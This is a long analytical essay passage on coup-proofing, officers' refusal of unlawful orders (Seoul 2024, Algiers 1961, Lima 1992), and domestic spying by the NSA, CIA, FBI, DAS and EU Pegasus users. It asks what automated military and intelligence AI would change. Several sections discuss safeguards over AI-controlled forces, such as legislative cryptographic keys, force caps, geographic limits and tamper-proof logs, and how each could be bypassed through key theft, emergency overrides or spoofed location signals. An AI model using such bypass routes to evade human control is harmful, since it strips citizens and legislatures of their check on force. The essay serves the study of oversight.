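Coup-proofing may also harm civilians. In her book *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Greitens compared security services by whether they were fragmented into competing agencies and whether they recruited only from a narrow social group. Both features help a dictator who fears a coup, but Greitens found that they are associated with more violence against the population. Competing agencies that do not share information know less about who their opponents are, and people from a narrow group have fewer ties to those they police. Her *Coercive Institutions and State Violence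 under Authoritarianism* (2013), a talk on the same research, compared Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea during the Cold War. In Taiwan, violence was high in the regime's early years and then fell, while in the Philippines it grew worse over the course of the dictatorship.

AI complicates this finding because better surveillance could give even a fragmented service the information it lacks, and so reduce indiscriminate violence. The service might then arrest only the opposition's organisers, perhaps fifty people. Fewer people would be hurt, but the opposition would be just as defeated, so counting deaths would miss much of the domestic repression that AI makes possible.

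### Democracies and leaders who give the order

Established democracies barely figure in this research. Jin's measure of coup-proofing, which covers 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, excludes long-term democracies. De Bruin says her book is about countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. Pilster and Böhmelt (2012), in *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?*, examined whether democracies use these methods less. If they do, counterbalancing cannot be the main reason they have so few coups, and there are few examples of how counterbalancing would work in a democracy.

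An absence of coups also does not prove that civilians are in control. The dissertation *Institutional Foundations of Military Coups* argues that parliamentary systems have fewer coups partly because military elites can get the policies and influence they want without staging one.

A larger problem is that the studies count a precaution as successful if the leader keeps his office. De Bruin defines a coup attempt as an illegal move, from within the regime, to seize executive authority. But leaders themselves often order security forces to act against their own people, and De Bruin's book does not cover self-coups. By this measure, Saddam Hussein is one of the great successes of coup-proofing, even though his overlapping security agencies terrorised Iraqis for decades.

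Some findings may therefore reverse when the danger comes from the leader. A presidential guard resists the army because its members will lose their positions if the president falls. For the same reason, they have a strong motive to help him if he cancels an election, while the army he was trying to keep in check might refuse. De Bruin's explanation for why coups fail still applies: people resist when they expect to lose from the result. To use this against a self-coup, a democracy would have to give some real control over force to people who would lose if the leader seized power unlawfully.

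Constitutions are one place to do this. Crouch and Sperfeldt (2025), in *Constitutional Coup-Proofing*, found 64 constitutions with clauses meant to prevent coups, 51 of them in countries that had lived under military rule. They describe five strategies:

- A preamble condemns past coups.
- An inviolability clause declares that the constitution stays in force even if someone overthrows the government.
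- Citizens have a right or duty to resist, which also encourages officers and civil servants to withhold cooperation.
- People who led or helped a coup may not hold public office.
- The constitution itself makes taking part in a coup a crime.

Their study classifies the wording of these clauses and does not measure whether they work, but some of the cases are discouraging. In 1994, the Central African Republic adopted a constitutional preamble opposing any seizure of power by force. The former army chief François Bozizé took power in a coup in 2003, and his 2004 constitution kept a similar declaration. In the Republic of Congo, a democratic government condemned coups in its 1992 constitution. Denis Sassou Nguesso ousted the elected government in 1997 and kept the condemnation in two later constitutions, the second of which let him run for another term.

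Crouch and Sperfeldt leave out self-coups, although they note that these are becoming more common. A right to resist could in principle also be used against an elected leader. Hungary's 2011 constitution, written by Viktor Orbán's own party, contains such a right, but it did not stop him from weakening the courts by legal means. A leader who changes the law step by step may never do anything that clearly triggers the clause.

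The clauses may be more useful to people who are already inclined to refuse. An officer or an engineer can point to a constitutional duty when ordered to take part in something unlawful, and a ban on holding office gives ambitious collaborators a reason to hesitate. These incentives don't affect machines, so in an automated force they would have to work on the people who command, maintain and supply it.

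### Dividing control of AI

De Bruin's counterweights are forces outside the army's chain of command, with interests of their own. Forethought's proposal to buy military AI from several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, but models from three companies meet neither condition if one commander controls them all. Powell found that the number of ground combat organisations made no significant difference, which is another reason not to expect much from variety alone.

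The better argument for using several suppliers is technical, since a defect in one company's model would affect only part of the force. Coup statistics cannot confirm this, because no human army has had thousands of soldiers with exactly the same defect. The suppliers' shares would also have to be fairly even, because a force gains little protection from other suppliers if one company's model runs 90 percent of its weapons.

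Separate control by different branches of government has more support in the research. A legislature or a court stands to lose power in a self-coup, so it has the kind of motive that De Bruin found in forces that resist. However, separate control of human forces can be overridden. American state governors command the National Guard, for example, but the president can take it under federal command in some circumstances. Separate control of AI would protect against a president only if he could not override it in the same way.

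Giving the legislature armed drones would carry the same risk of civil war as other armed counterweights. A veto would be safer, perhaps one that works by letting the legislature hold one of the cryptographic keys that a large autonomous force needs to operate. The legislature could then disable the force by withholding its key, without having a rival force. But an enemy might try to disable the force by stealing or blocking the key, and the army would want a way to bypass it in wartime.

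The timing of such a division also matters. New counterweights can provoke the forces they are meant to restrain, and Sudduth's results suggest that leaders avoid adding them when an army is already dangerous. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from research showing that coup-proofing depends on timing. A legislature could probably divide control of autonomous weapons more easily before the army relies on them.

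Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. In a country of 50 million people, holding down the whole population would take the equivalent of a million personnel at Quinlivan's ratio for a conflict like Northern Ireland's. A coup can take only a few battalions, perhaps 3,000 soldiers. A cap set to prevent a long occupation would therefore be more than 300 times too high to prevent a seizure of the capital.

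A cap low enough to prevent that might leave a general with too few forces for an ordinary operation. One solution would be to let commanders exceed the cap for a fixed time with outside approval. The cap would also have to apply to the president, who could otherwise combine the forces of several obedient generals. The coup studies don't provide a number for the cap, but they support the idea behind it, that plotters need the means as well as the motive. However, the same few battalions can succeed or fail depending on what other forces do.

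Requiring several people to authorise an order is an obstacle to coordination. De Bruin found such obstacles less important than the motive to resist, so the identity of the authorisers matters more than their number. Five officials who owe their jobs to the president may add almost no protection. The rulers Quinlivan studied filled the crucial posts with relatives, and Jin describes leaders putting relatives and loyalists in charge of the defence and interior ministries. In a democracy, different bodies would have to appoint the authorisers, and the president should not be able to dismiss them during a crisis.

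An army also cannot wait for a committee's approval before every shot. The requirement would do less military harm if it applied only to a few rare decisions, such as sending autonomous weapons into the country's own cities, changing whose orders they accept or removing a restriction from their software. A plotter would need to make at least one of these decisions, but a commander fighting abroad would rarely need to make any.

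Geographic limits would build the first of those restrictions into the weapon, which would not work within certain borders or near a parliament. None of the statistical studies tested anything similar. The nearest human equivalent is a law that keeps the army out of internal security, which Crouch and Sperfeldt mention among the reforms that democracies use to keep soldiers under civilian control. A technical limit could be stronger than such a law because breaking it would take some engineering work as well as an order. It would also do little to hinder an army fighting overseas.

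A country that expects an invasion may have to fight in its own towns, so it cannot accept a permanent limit of this kind. It would need an override, which a leader planning a self-coup could use by claiming an emergency. False signals can also fool weapons that locate themselves by satellite. And the limit would cover only weapons that have to be near their targets, while an agency can monitor a citizen's messages or break into a newspaper's computers from anywhere in the world.

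## Soldiers and officials who refused orders

South Korea provides the fullest recent record of an elected president turning his security forces on a parliament. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and many of the people who received his orders have since testified about what they did. The constitution allowed a president to declare martial law, but the National Assembly could end it by majority vote. The outcome depended on whether 151 of the Assembly's 300 members could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers removed them.

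### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10:28 p.m. and accused the opposition, which held a majority in the Assembly, of sympathising with North Korea. About 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly's entrances, according to the constitutional law blog ICONnect.

Special forces were to follow by helicopter, but the crews needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that Kim refused three times, first at 10:46, because the crews would not say clearly why they were flying. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40, about 40 minutes late. The request did not meet an ordinary rule about flights, so Kim could refuse it without deciding whether martial law was constitutional.

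At 11:25 the army chief of staff, Park An-su, became martial law commander, and a decree banning political activity followed within minutes. Park asked the national police chief to close the Assembly, and officers began turning everyone away, including Assembly members. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes how the 67-year-old speaker climbed a fence to get in. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey and asked citizens to come and help. By about midnight more than 150 members had arrived. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, at least 280 special forces soldiers had also arrived by then.

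Yoon's orders became more explicit as the vote approached. The Constitutional Court found in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* that he told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, and others to "break down the doors" and drag out the people inside. He gave a similar order to Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, who passed it on. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was told to bring the members out, but he instructed his troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly's island. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki was told to remove the members and disperse the crowd, but he did very little. Soldiers smashed windows and entered the building, but Won writes that they never fired on anyone.

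The defence minister wanted the military's counterintelligence agency to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders. Yoon phoned Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the civilian intelligence service, to ask for help, but Hong did not give it. When the counterintelligence commander ordered his troops to seize the election commission's servers, all seven lawyers in his legal office objected. A lawyer in the army's 1st Corps advised that the corps's orders were illegal, and it sent no troops.

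Despite these refusals, other army corps sent troops, and soldiers entered the election commission, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed its computer systems.

The Assembly voted 190 to 0 at 1:02 a.m. to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave within minutes, and Yoon's cabinet formally lifted the decree at about 4:30 a.m. If Kim Moon-sang had approved the first request, the helicopters would have landed at around 11:00 p.m., an hour before enough members had gathered to vote. Because he did not, they landed only about 20 minutes before. Nobody can know whether the soldiers would have used the extra time, since many were reluctant anyway. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) also credits the speed of the opposition members and the support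 they received across party lines.

### What the courts found

Some who seemed to have refused had in fact done much of what Yoon wanted. A few days after the crisis, Kwak Jong-keun said he had received the order to drag members out but had not passed it on. OPB's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024) quotes him saying that the order was clearly illegal and that anyone who carried it out would later have to answer for it. But The Korea Times (2024) reported that he had relayed the defence minister's demands to commanders in the field.

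In September 2026 a Seoul court found that Kwak had played the leading part in the attempt to stop the vote. It sentenced him to nine years in prison, reducing the term because he had testified consistently from the start, as Choi Ki-chul (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 reported. Four other commanders received between 10 and 18 years. The judges gave Lee Jin-woo some credit for sending his men unarmed but attributed the lack of violence mainly to hesitant field commanders, soldiers and citizens.

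Won counts the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, among those who objected, because he did not help arrest Assembly members or track down the people on Yoon's list. But he had also sent the officers who closed the Assembly. Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court removed him for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful. A criminal court sentenced him to 12 years, according to Financial News (2026). Officials who refuse only the worst part of an unlawful plan may still do enough for it to succeed.

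In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The decisive act was sending troops to paralyse the Assembly. The judges held that declaring martial law without proper grounds was not in itself insurrection, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains. A soldier called out at 10:30 p.m. therefore had weaker grounds for refusing than one ordered at midnight to drag out elected members.

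Yoon has appealed, prosecutors want the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest became final in July 2026. In November the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

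Prosecutors have had trouble proving what others knew. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court voted 9 to 3 in November to overturn former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for aiding martial law. The court found too little proof that he meant to help and sent the case back to the High Court.

### Algiers and Lima

Soldiers who refused orders also helped defeat a putsch in French Algeria. On the night of 21 April 1961 a parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion seized Algiers for a group of retired generals, who wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. Many officers waited to see who would win. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on radio and television and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many stayed in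 their barracks or obstructed officers who had joined the revolt. Air crews flew transport planes to mainland France, so the paratroopers could not use them to reach Paris. The putsch's leader, Maurice Challe, surrendered on 26 April and later received a 15-year sentence.

Those conscripts were obeying the president, whereas the officers in Seoul had to defy theirs. De Gaulle took emergency powers during the revolt and kept them until the end of September, so the soldiers' loyalty strengthened a leader governing with fewer checks than usual.

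In Peru the armed forces backed President Alberto Fujimori when he announced on television on 5 April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Troops surrounded Congress, and soldiers detained politicians and journalists. The military high command declared its support the same night. Fujimori and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had already put allies in the top posts. Members of Congress met in private and swore in a vice-president as head of state, but he never gained control of the government. A group of officers tried to remove Fujimori that November, but they failed and went to prison.

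| | South Korea, 2024 | France, 1961 | Peru, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the unlawful orders | The president | Rebel generals | The president |
| Legal clarity | High for orders to remove members, lower for the first deployment | High, because the president personally forbade obedience | High, because the constitution did not let him close Congress |
| Public information | Live television and members' own livestreams | De Gaulle's broadcast, which reached the barracks | Fujimori's broadcast, with soldiers sent to media offices |
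| Time to hesitate | About two and a half hours before the vote | About four days | Very little, because the high command backed him at once |
| Expected punishment | For disobeying if Yoon won, for obeying if he lost | For joining the putsch, from a government still in office | For disobeying, from a president and high command acting together |
| Public opinion | Crowds defended the Assembly | Most voters had backed de Gaulle's Algerian policy in a referendum | Polls showed about four in five Peruvians in favour |

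Expected punishment probably explains more of the difference than legal clarity does. Legal clarity was not enough in Peru, where the constitution stated that nobody owed obedience to a usurping government but the armed forces followed Fujimori anyway. The punishment soldiers expect depends on who looks likely to win. In Seoul, the defence minister warned commanders that he would treat failure to obey as insubordination, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law*. That threat lost much of its force once soldiers could see the Assembly gathering. In both Seoul and Algiers, a lawful authority was still functioning in public, and soldiers who held back could expect its protection.

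Three cases are not enough to separate these causes, because several of the causes changed together. The cases are also famous, and were chosen with their outcomes already known. Historians rarely hear of a captain who refused an order and was replaced within the hour, or of an order that a leader never gave because he expected refusal. The cases show that refusal can stop a self-coup, but not how often it does.

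### The duty to disobey in American law

American troops must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, but the law makes refusal riskier than obedience when an order's lawfulness is in doubt. Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* cites rulings in which military courts presume that an order is lawful and hold that anyone who disobeys does so at their own risk. Troops have a duty to disobey only when an order requires a crime and is so far beyond the commander's authority that no one could rationally doubt it is unlawful. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. A serviceman who refused an anthrax vaccination, wrongly believing that he could, received 30 days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

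The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Trump v. United States* widened the gap in legal risk between presidents and soldiers. It gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts. The ruling does not make an unlawful order lawful or protect the soldier who carries it out.

Ghiotto examines a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to kill a political rival. In his version, the president has lost an election, blames his opponent for an insurgency and invokes the Insurrection Act, which lets presidents use the military at home. The legal argument gives the order what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of lawfulness". Officers have little training in such questions, and the military lawyers who advise them have limited authority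 and careers to protect. Ghiotto fears that the military could lead a presidential coup when it should be the final check on one.

His argument is less persuasive for an assassination, which most soldiers would recognise as murder, than for orders that resemble ordinary security work, such as closing a building or detaining people under an emergency law. South Korea partly supports his view of military lawyers, but it also gives some reason for hope, because lawyers raised some of the clearest objections that night.

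In the United States, even restating the duty has become politically contentious. On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or intelligence services, released a video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. Donald Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". A former military lawyer replied in the Deccan Herald article *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* that he had taught thousands of soldiers the same rule. The Pentagon opened an investigation of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, who remains subject to military law as a retired naval officer.

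The members described the duty correctly, but a general reminder is not enough for a soldier to identify which orders are unlawful. Critics could reasonably worry that it encourages troops to act on their own political judgement. Threatening people who repeat the rule is also risky because it may teach troops that asking about an order's legality is disloyal.

### What troops say they would do

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the law even against orders, while 9 percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know and 2 percent declined to comment. When asked to describe unlawful orders in their own words, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians.

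Their answers about particular orders were less reassuring. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, who worked on the survey, write in Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) that between a third and a half would refuse specific unlawful orders, such as torturing prisoners, shooting or starving civilians, or using a nuclear weapon against a city. Among troops who answered the nuclear question first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who first had to think about the duty to disobey. Reminding troops that shooting civilians breaks international law raised their willingness to refuse by 8 percentage points.

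So reminders like the 2025 video may have some effect, at least on what people say. Carpenter and Santoso do not explain in the article how they recruited the troops, so the percentages may not hold for the whole military. The orders they describe also involve atrocities, and troops might answer quite differently if asked about an order to seal off Congress.

*Polarization versus Professionalism* is more relevant to the use of the military at home. In this experiment, members of the public and mid-career officers considered two hypothetical outbreaks of partisan unrest in the United States. Much of the public supported sending in the military, but nearly 75 percent of the officers opposed it in any scenario. Opposing a deployment in a survey is much easier than refusing to take part, particularly if the deployment is legal.

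UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Carpenter as saying that whether troops would really disobey is "a murkier question". Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s suggest that people may disobey far less often than expected. Psychology students predicted that about 1 percent of participants would keep giving a stranger what looked like dangerous electric shocks, up to the maximum, but 26 of 40 did so in the first experiment. Minow (2007), in *The Dilemma of the Superior Orders Defence*, draws on this research to argue that ordinary soldiers are badly placed to prevent atrocities.

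Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that when some troops disobey, it becomes easier for others. She also found that open refusal was the most effective. Much of the resistance in Seoul was quieter, but a short delay was enough there because the Assembly needed only a few hours.

### What automation would have to replace

People obstructed Yoon in several ways, and an AI model trained to refuse unlawful orders would reproduce only some of them. It could refuse to locate politicians for arrest, as Hong did. Reproducing Kim Moon-sang's delay would require a separate mechanism, such as software that holds a mission until someone states its purpose and a second office approves it. Armies buy automation partly to eliminate such delays, so they would probably keep this one only if the law required it.

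Legal advice may be easier to automate. An army cannot assign a lawyer to every sergeant, but an AI system could check each order in seconds. Its advice would still depend on what its users told it. The helicopter crews refused to explain their flight, and a system given only a destination and a landing time might detect no legal problem.

A soldier's physical presence is harder to replace. Outside the Assembly, the opposition spokesperson Ahn Gwi-ryeong grabbed a soldier's rifle and shouted, "Aren't you ashamed?" The soldier raised the weapon towards her, then retreated. If the military had used remotely operated or autonomous drones instead, no soldier would have had to face her in person.

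Officers also told parliament and the courts what had happened. Within a week, Kwak told members of the Assembly about Yoon's call, and Kim Hyung-ki later testified at the impeachment trial. Forethought proposes that governments keep full logs of their AI use and that software automatically report suspicious activity to an outside body, such as a court or congressional committee. Those records could be more reliable than an officer's memory. But South Korean courts found Yoon had falsified the official martial law proclamation and later destroyed it, so the outside body would need its own copy of the logs.

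Logs would record what someone told the machine to do, but they would not always show what the people involved intended, which prosecutors had trouble proving in the case against Han. Prosecutors would still need human witnesses like Kwak, and an automated force would leave them fewer to call.

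## Official inquiries into agencies that spied at home

South Korean courts and investigators heard from the people involved in martial law within weeks, but secret surveillance usually takes much longer to reach an inquiry. The fullest record comes from the US Senate's Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church in 1975 and 1976, which obtained internal files and testimony from the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that agencies had investigated many people not suspected of a crime and had regularly collected personal and political information that the government had no legitimate reason to hold.

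### Five American programmes

| Programme | Years | Scale | Legal basis claimed | Who outside the agency knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, COINTELPRO | 1956–1971 | More than 2,000 covert actions | A general duty to counter subversion and violence | Some attorneys general and cabinet members, about parts of it | Burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971 |
| NSA, SHAMROCK | 1945–1975 | Millions of telegrams | Foreign intelligence, with assurances from the Truman administration | A few telegraph company staff and senior officials | Official documents and press reports in 1975 |
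| NSA watch lists, called MINARET from 1969 | Early 1960s–1973 | About 1,200 Americans on the list for civil disturbances | Executive directives on foreign intelligence | The agencies that supplied names, and several cabinet members | Justice Department officials learned of it in 1973, and the public in 1975 |
| CIA, Operation CHAOS | 1967–1974 | Files on about 7,200 Americans and an index of some 300,000 names | A presidential request to look for foreign influence | The White House and the FBI | *The New York Times*, December 1974 |
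| Army surveillance of civilians | Mid-1960s to about 1971 | Files on at least 100,000 Americans | Preparing troops to deal with riots | White House and Justice Department officials | A former Army captain's magazine article in 1970 |

The FBI's COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", went well beyond watching people. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) called the name a misnomer for covert action at home. The FBI targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, black organisations and the New Left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people sacked. In Chicago, one letter falsely warned the leader of a street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him.

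The FBI started the secret programme partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited what the government could do openly against dissident groups. The Church Committee found that officials often did not consider whether intelligence programmes were legal, and at other times knowingly ignored the law because they believed it did not apply to national security work.

The CIA was under clearer legal limits, since its 1947 charter denied it police powers and internal security functions. The Church Committee treated CHAOS, the agency's domestic spying program, as a violation of that charter. Presidents Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon both wanted evidence that foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The CIA kept looking for it even after repeatedly telling them it had found little.

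The Army's domestic spying programme became public first because it employed so many people. Christopher Pyle, who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, described it in *The Washington Monthly* in January 1970, and Senator Sam Ervin held hearings the following year. L. Britt Snider, a member of Ervin's staff, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he moved to the Church Committee in 1975.

### Telegrams and watch lists

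SHAMROCK grew out of wartime censorship, which had given the military access to all international telegrams. In August 1945 two Army representatives went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages in peacetime. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed, provided the attorney general did not rule it illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse, and ITT's president agreed on the same condition. The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part.

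The executives wanted protection from prosecution. In 1947 the defense secretary, James Forrestal, gave ITT and RCA assurances in President Harry Truman's name, but warned that these could not bind his successors. In 1948 his office asked Congress to change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in closed session, though not unanimously. The Pentagon's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The companies received assurances again in 1949 and apparently never asked for them after that, although the programme ran for another 26 years.

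At first the number of telegrams protected most Americans from having theirs read. NSA staff sorted microfilm and paper tape by hand, and several witnesses doubted that they could have picked out messages by content. RCA then began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could sort it electronically against lists of names and phrases. This let the agency find particular Americans' messages in traffic it had first sought for foreign governments' coded messages. The NSA never told the companies what it extracted from the tapes, and they did not ask. In the last two or three years of the programme, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month.

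Better sorting turned a foreign intelligence programme into a domestic one without a new law or a new source of data. This is the closest historical parallel to what AI may do with data that agencies already hold.

Other agencies supplied most of the names of Americans whose messages the NSA looked for. In the early 1960s there were only a few, and the messages mainly concerned dealings with Cuba or threats to the president. In October 1967 General William Yarborough, head of Army intelligence, asked the NSA for continuing information about foreign influence on "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. Over the next six years the FBI alone submitted about 950 American names. The resulting messages included one about a peace concert and one that mentioned a senator's wife. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant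 foreign support or control of domestic dissidents, though the NSA's director, Lew Allen, testified that his agency's work had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States.

A separate list concerned drugs. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau believed that traffickers were arranging deals from a telephone booth in Grand Central Station. It concluded that it could not legally tap the booth, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuit that carried the calls, which also carried calls from cities all over the country. The CIA joined in late 1972 but withdrew after about three months when its general counsel objected. The NSA continued until June 1973.

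Courts helped end the watch lists, although no court ruled on them. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for national security reasons. Judges were also making prosecutors disclose surveillance of defendants, which in 1973 led Justice Department officials to discover that the NSA had intercepted the messages of people they were prosecuting. The government dropped the case to avoid revealing how the messages had been intercepted. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, told the NSA that the lists were legally questionable, and it gave them up that autumn. It could have resumed them on a president's order, because Congress did not pass a law on such surveillance until 1978.

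Few officials were punished for spying at home. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI leaders, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of authorising illegal break-ins during the hunt for the Weather Underground, a radical group. President Ronald Reagan pardoned both the following year.

### Colombia's presidential intelligence agency

Colombia's Administrative Department of Security (DAS) reported directly to the president. Under Álvaro Uribe, president from 2002 to 2010, it spied on Supreme Court judges, opposition politicians, journalists and human rights lawyers. The judges were investigating links between politicians, many of them Uribe's allies, and right-wing paramilitary groups. The magazine *Semana* exposed the wiretapping in February 2009, and Uribe's successor, Juan Manuel Santos, abolished the agency in 2011.

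Colombian courts convicted more senior officials than American courts had. In 2015 the Supreme Court sentenced María del Pilar Hurtado, a former director of the DAS intelligence agency, to 14 years in prison, and Bernardo Moreno, one of former president Álvaro Uribe's closest aides, to eight years. Uribe denied ordering the surveillance. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later held Colombia responsible for spying on a lawyers' collective for many years. Its judgment, published in 2024, recognised a right to see and correct personal data in intelligence files.

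Abolishing the DAS did not end domestic spying in Colombia. In 2020 *Semana* revealed that army intelligence units had compiled files on more than 130 people, including reporters and politicians. A government that closes one agency may still have others with similar equipment, whose officers have the same wish to please their superiors.

### Spyware in the European Union

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. Wahl's *EP Recommendation on Lessons Learned from Misused Spyware* (2023) explains that the European Parliament set up its PEGA committee in March 2022, after it emerged that clients in more than 50 countries had used Pegasus to watch journalists, activists, lawyers and politicians. The Parliament found illegitimate use in at least four member states: Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain. Polskie Radio's *European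 Parliament committee condemns spyware abuse in several EU countries* (2023) records that the committee adopted its final report in May 2023 by 30 votes to 3. The European Parliament's announcement, *Spyware*, condemned efforts to intimidate the opposition, silence critical media and manipulate elections.

In Poland, forensic researchers found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, when he was running the opposition's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. After a change of government, the prosecutor general reported in 2024 that Polish agencies had used Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, not all of them improperly. Prosecutors accuse the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro of misusing a fund for crime victims, including by using it to pay for the spyware. He denies wrongdoing, and Hungary granted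 him asylum in January 2026.

Hungarian law let the justice minister approve national security surveillance without a court, which in effect left the government to supervise itself. Phones belonging to investigative reporters and others carried traces of Pegasus spyware, but the country's data protection authority announced in 2022 that it had found no unlawful use.

Greece's intelligence service tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis shortly before he became leader of an opposition party. Around the same time, someone tried to infect his phone with Predator spyware. The data protection authority identified 87 Predator targets, and the intelligence service had also tapped at least 27 of them. A Supreme Court prosecutor nevertheless found in 2024 that no state agency had used Predator. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to companies that marketed it, but the convictions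 did not settle who had chosen the targets.

In Spain, researchers identified at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement who had been targeted with spyware. They included two members of the European Parliament, Diana Riba and Jordi Solé, according to Greens/EFA's *EU Parliament votes in favour of ending surveillance spyware* (2023). The head of Spain's intelligence service told legislators that a judge had approved surveillance of 18 people, but the other cases remain largely unexplained. The government dismissed her in May 2022.

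PEGA had much less power than the Church Committee because it could not force governments to testify or hand over files. The European Parliament backed its proposals by 411 votes to 97. EUbusiness reported that they included a call for Hungary and Poland to restore judicial independence and their oversight bodies. The proposals are not binding, so only a government willing to limit itself would act on that call.

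### Six recurring failures

The NSA's mandate was vague. It had no charter from Congress, and the meaning of "foreign intelligence" changed with what policymakers wanted to know. Yarborough's request named no organisations, so other officials decided whom it covered. AI would probably make the problem of vague orders worse, because a shortage of staff limits what an agency can do with them. At one minute each, reading 150,000 telegrams a month would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time analysts. If a telegram averages 200 tokens, a language model charging 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for $3 a month. But someone would have to write the model's instructions, and an outsider could check those more easily than the analysts' unwritten understanding of their orders.

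*Foreign threats as a pretext.* Officials had some reason to look for foreign money or direction behind the protests, but they treated each failure to find it as a reason to search harder. The NSA searched for Americans by name, yet described their messages as an "incidental" result of foreign interception. AI could give officials more leads that look like evidence of foreign involvement. If a system checked a million activists, ten of whom really worked for a foreign government, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false leads. An official could cite any of them as a reason to continue. A careful agency could use the same technology to rule out suspects faster, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has to report the error rate.

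Secrecy has hindered oversight of domestic spying. From 1969 the NSA gave its reports on Americans no serial numbers, kept them out of its regular files and removed its own name from them. It had asked some recipients to destroy or return such material within two weeks, a rule it did not apply even to its most sensitive legitimate intelligence. In Greece, after a journalist asked the communications watchdog whether the state had tapped him, parliament barred the watchdog from telling people whether they had been tapped in national security cases. The automatic logs that Forethought proposes would improve on paper files only if the agency could not turn them off.

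*Demand from the top.* Yarborough testified that he knew of no direct order from President Johnson, but that there was a lot of evidence of Johnson's deep interest. Leaders often need only make their wishes known. Rivalry between agencies sometimes stopped surveillance from expanding. In 1970 Nixon approved a plan by his aide Tom Charles Huston to expand domestic surveillance, then withdrew it within days after the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, objected. Hoover was not defending civil liberties, since the FBI was still running COINTELPRO. The same discussions produced a proposal for the FBI to take over SHAMROCK to learn more about unrest, which failed because the FBI did not want the responsibility and the NSA did not want to upset the telegraph companies. An AI system has no institutional interests to protect, so automation would remove this accidental check and make the leader's wishes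 easier to carry out.

The Church Committee found that at least two attorneys general and two defense secretaries knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and that none of them stopped it. The government's intelligence board received notice of the Army's request but never discussed the targeting of Americans. When investigators asked three of the cabinet members about the watch lists, none could recall them. But an NSA official's note for the file showed that he had personally taken a memorandum on the subject to one of the three, John Mitchell. AI would not remove overseers' motive for avoiding such knowledge, but software that recorded when a minister opened a report could make ignorance harder to claim. AI could also summarise material that overseers now have no time to read.

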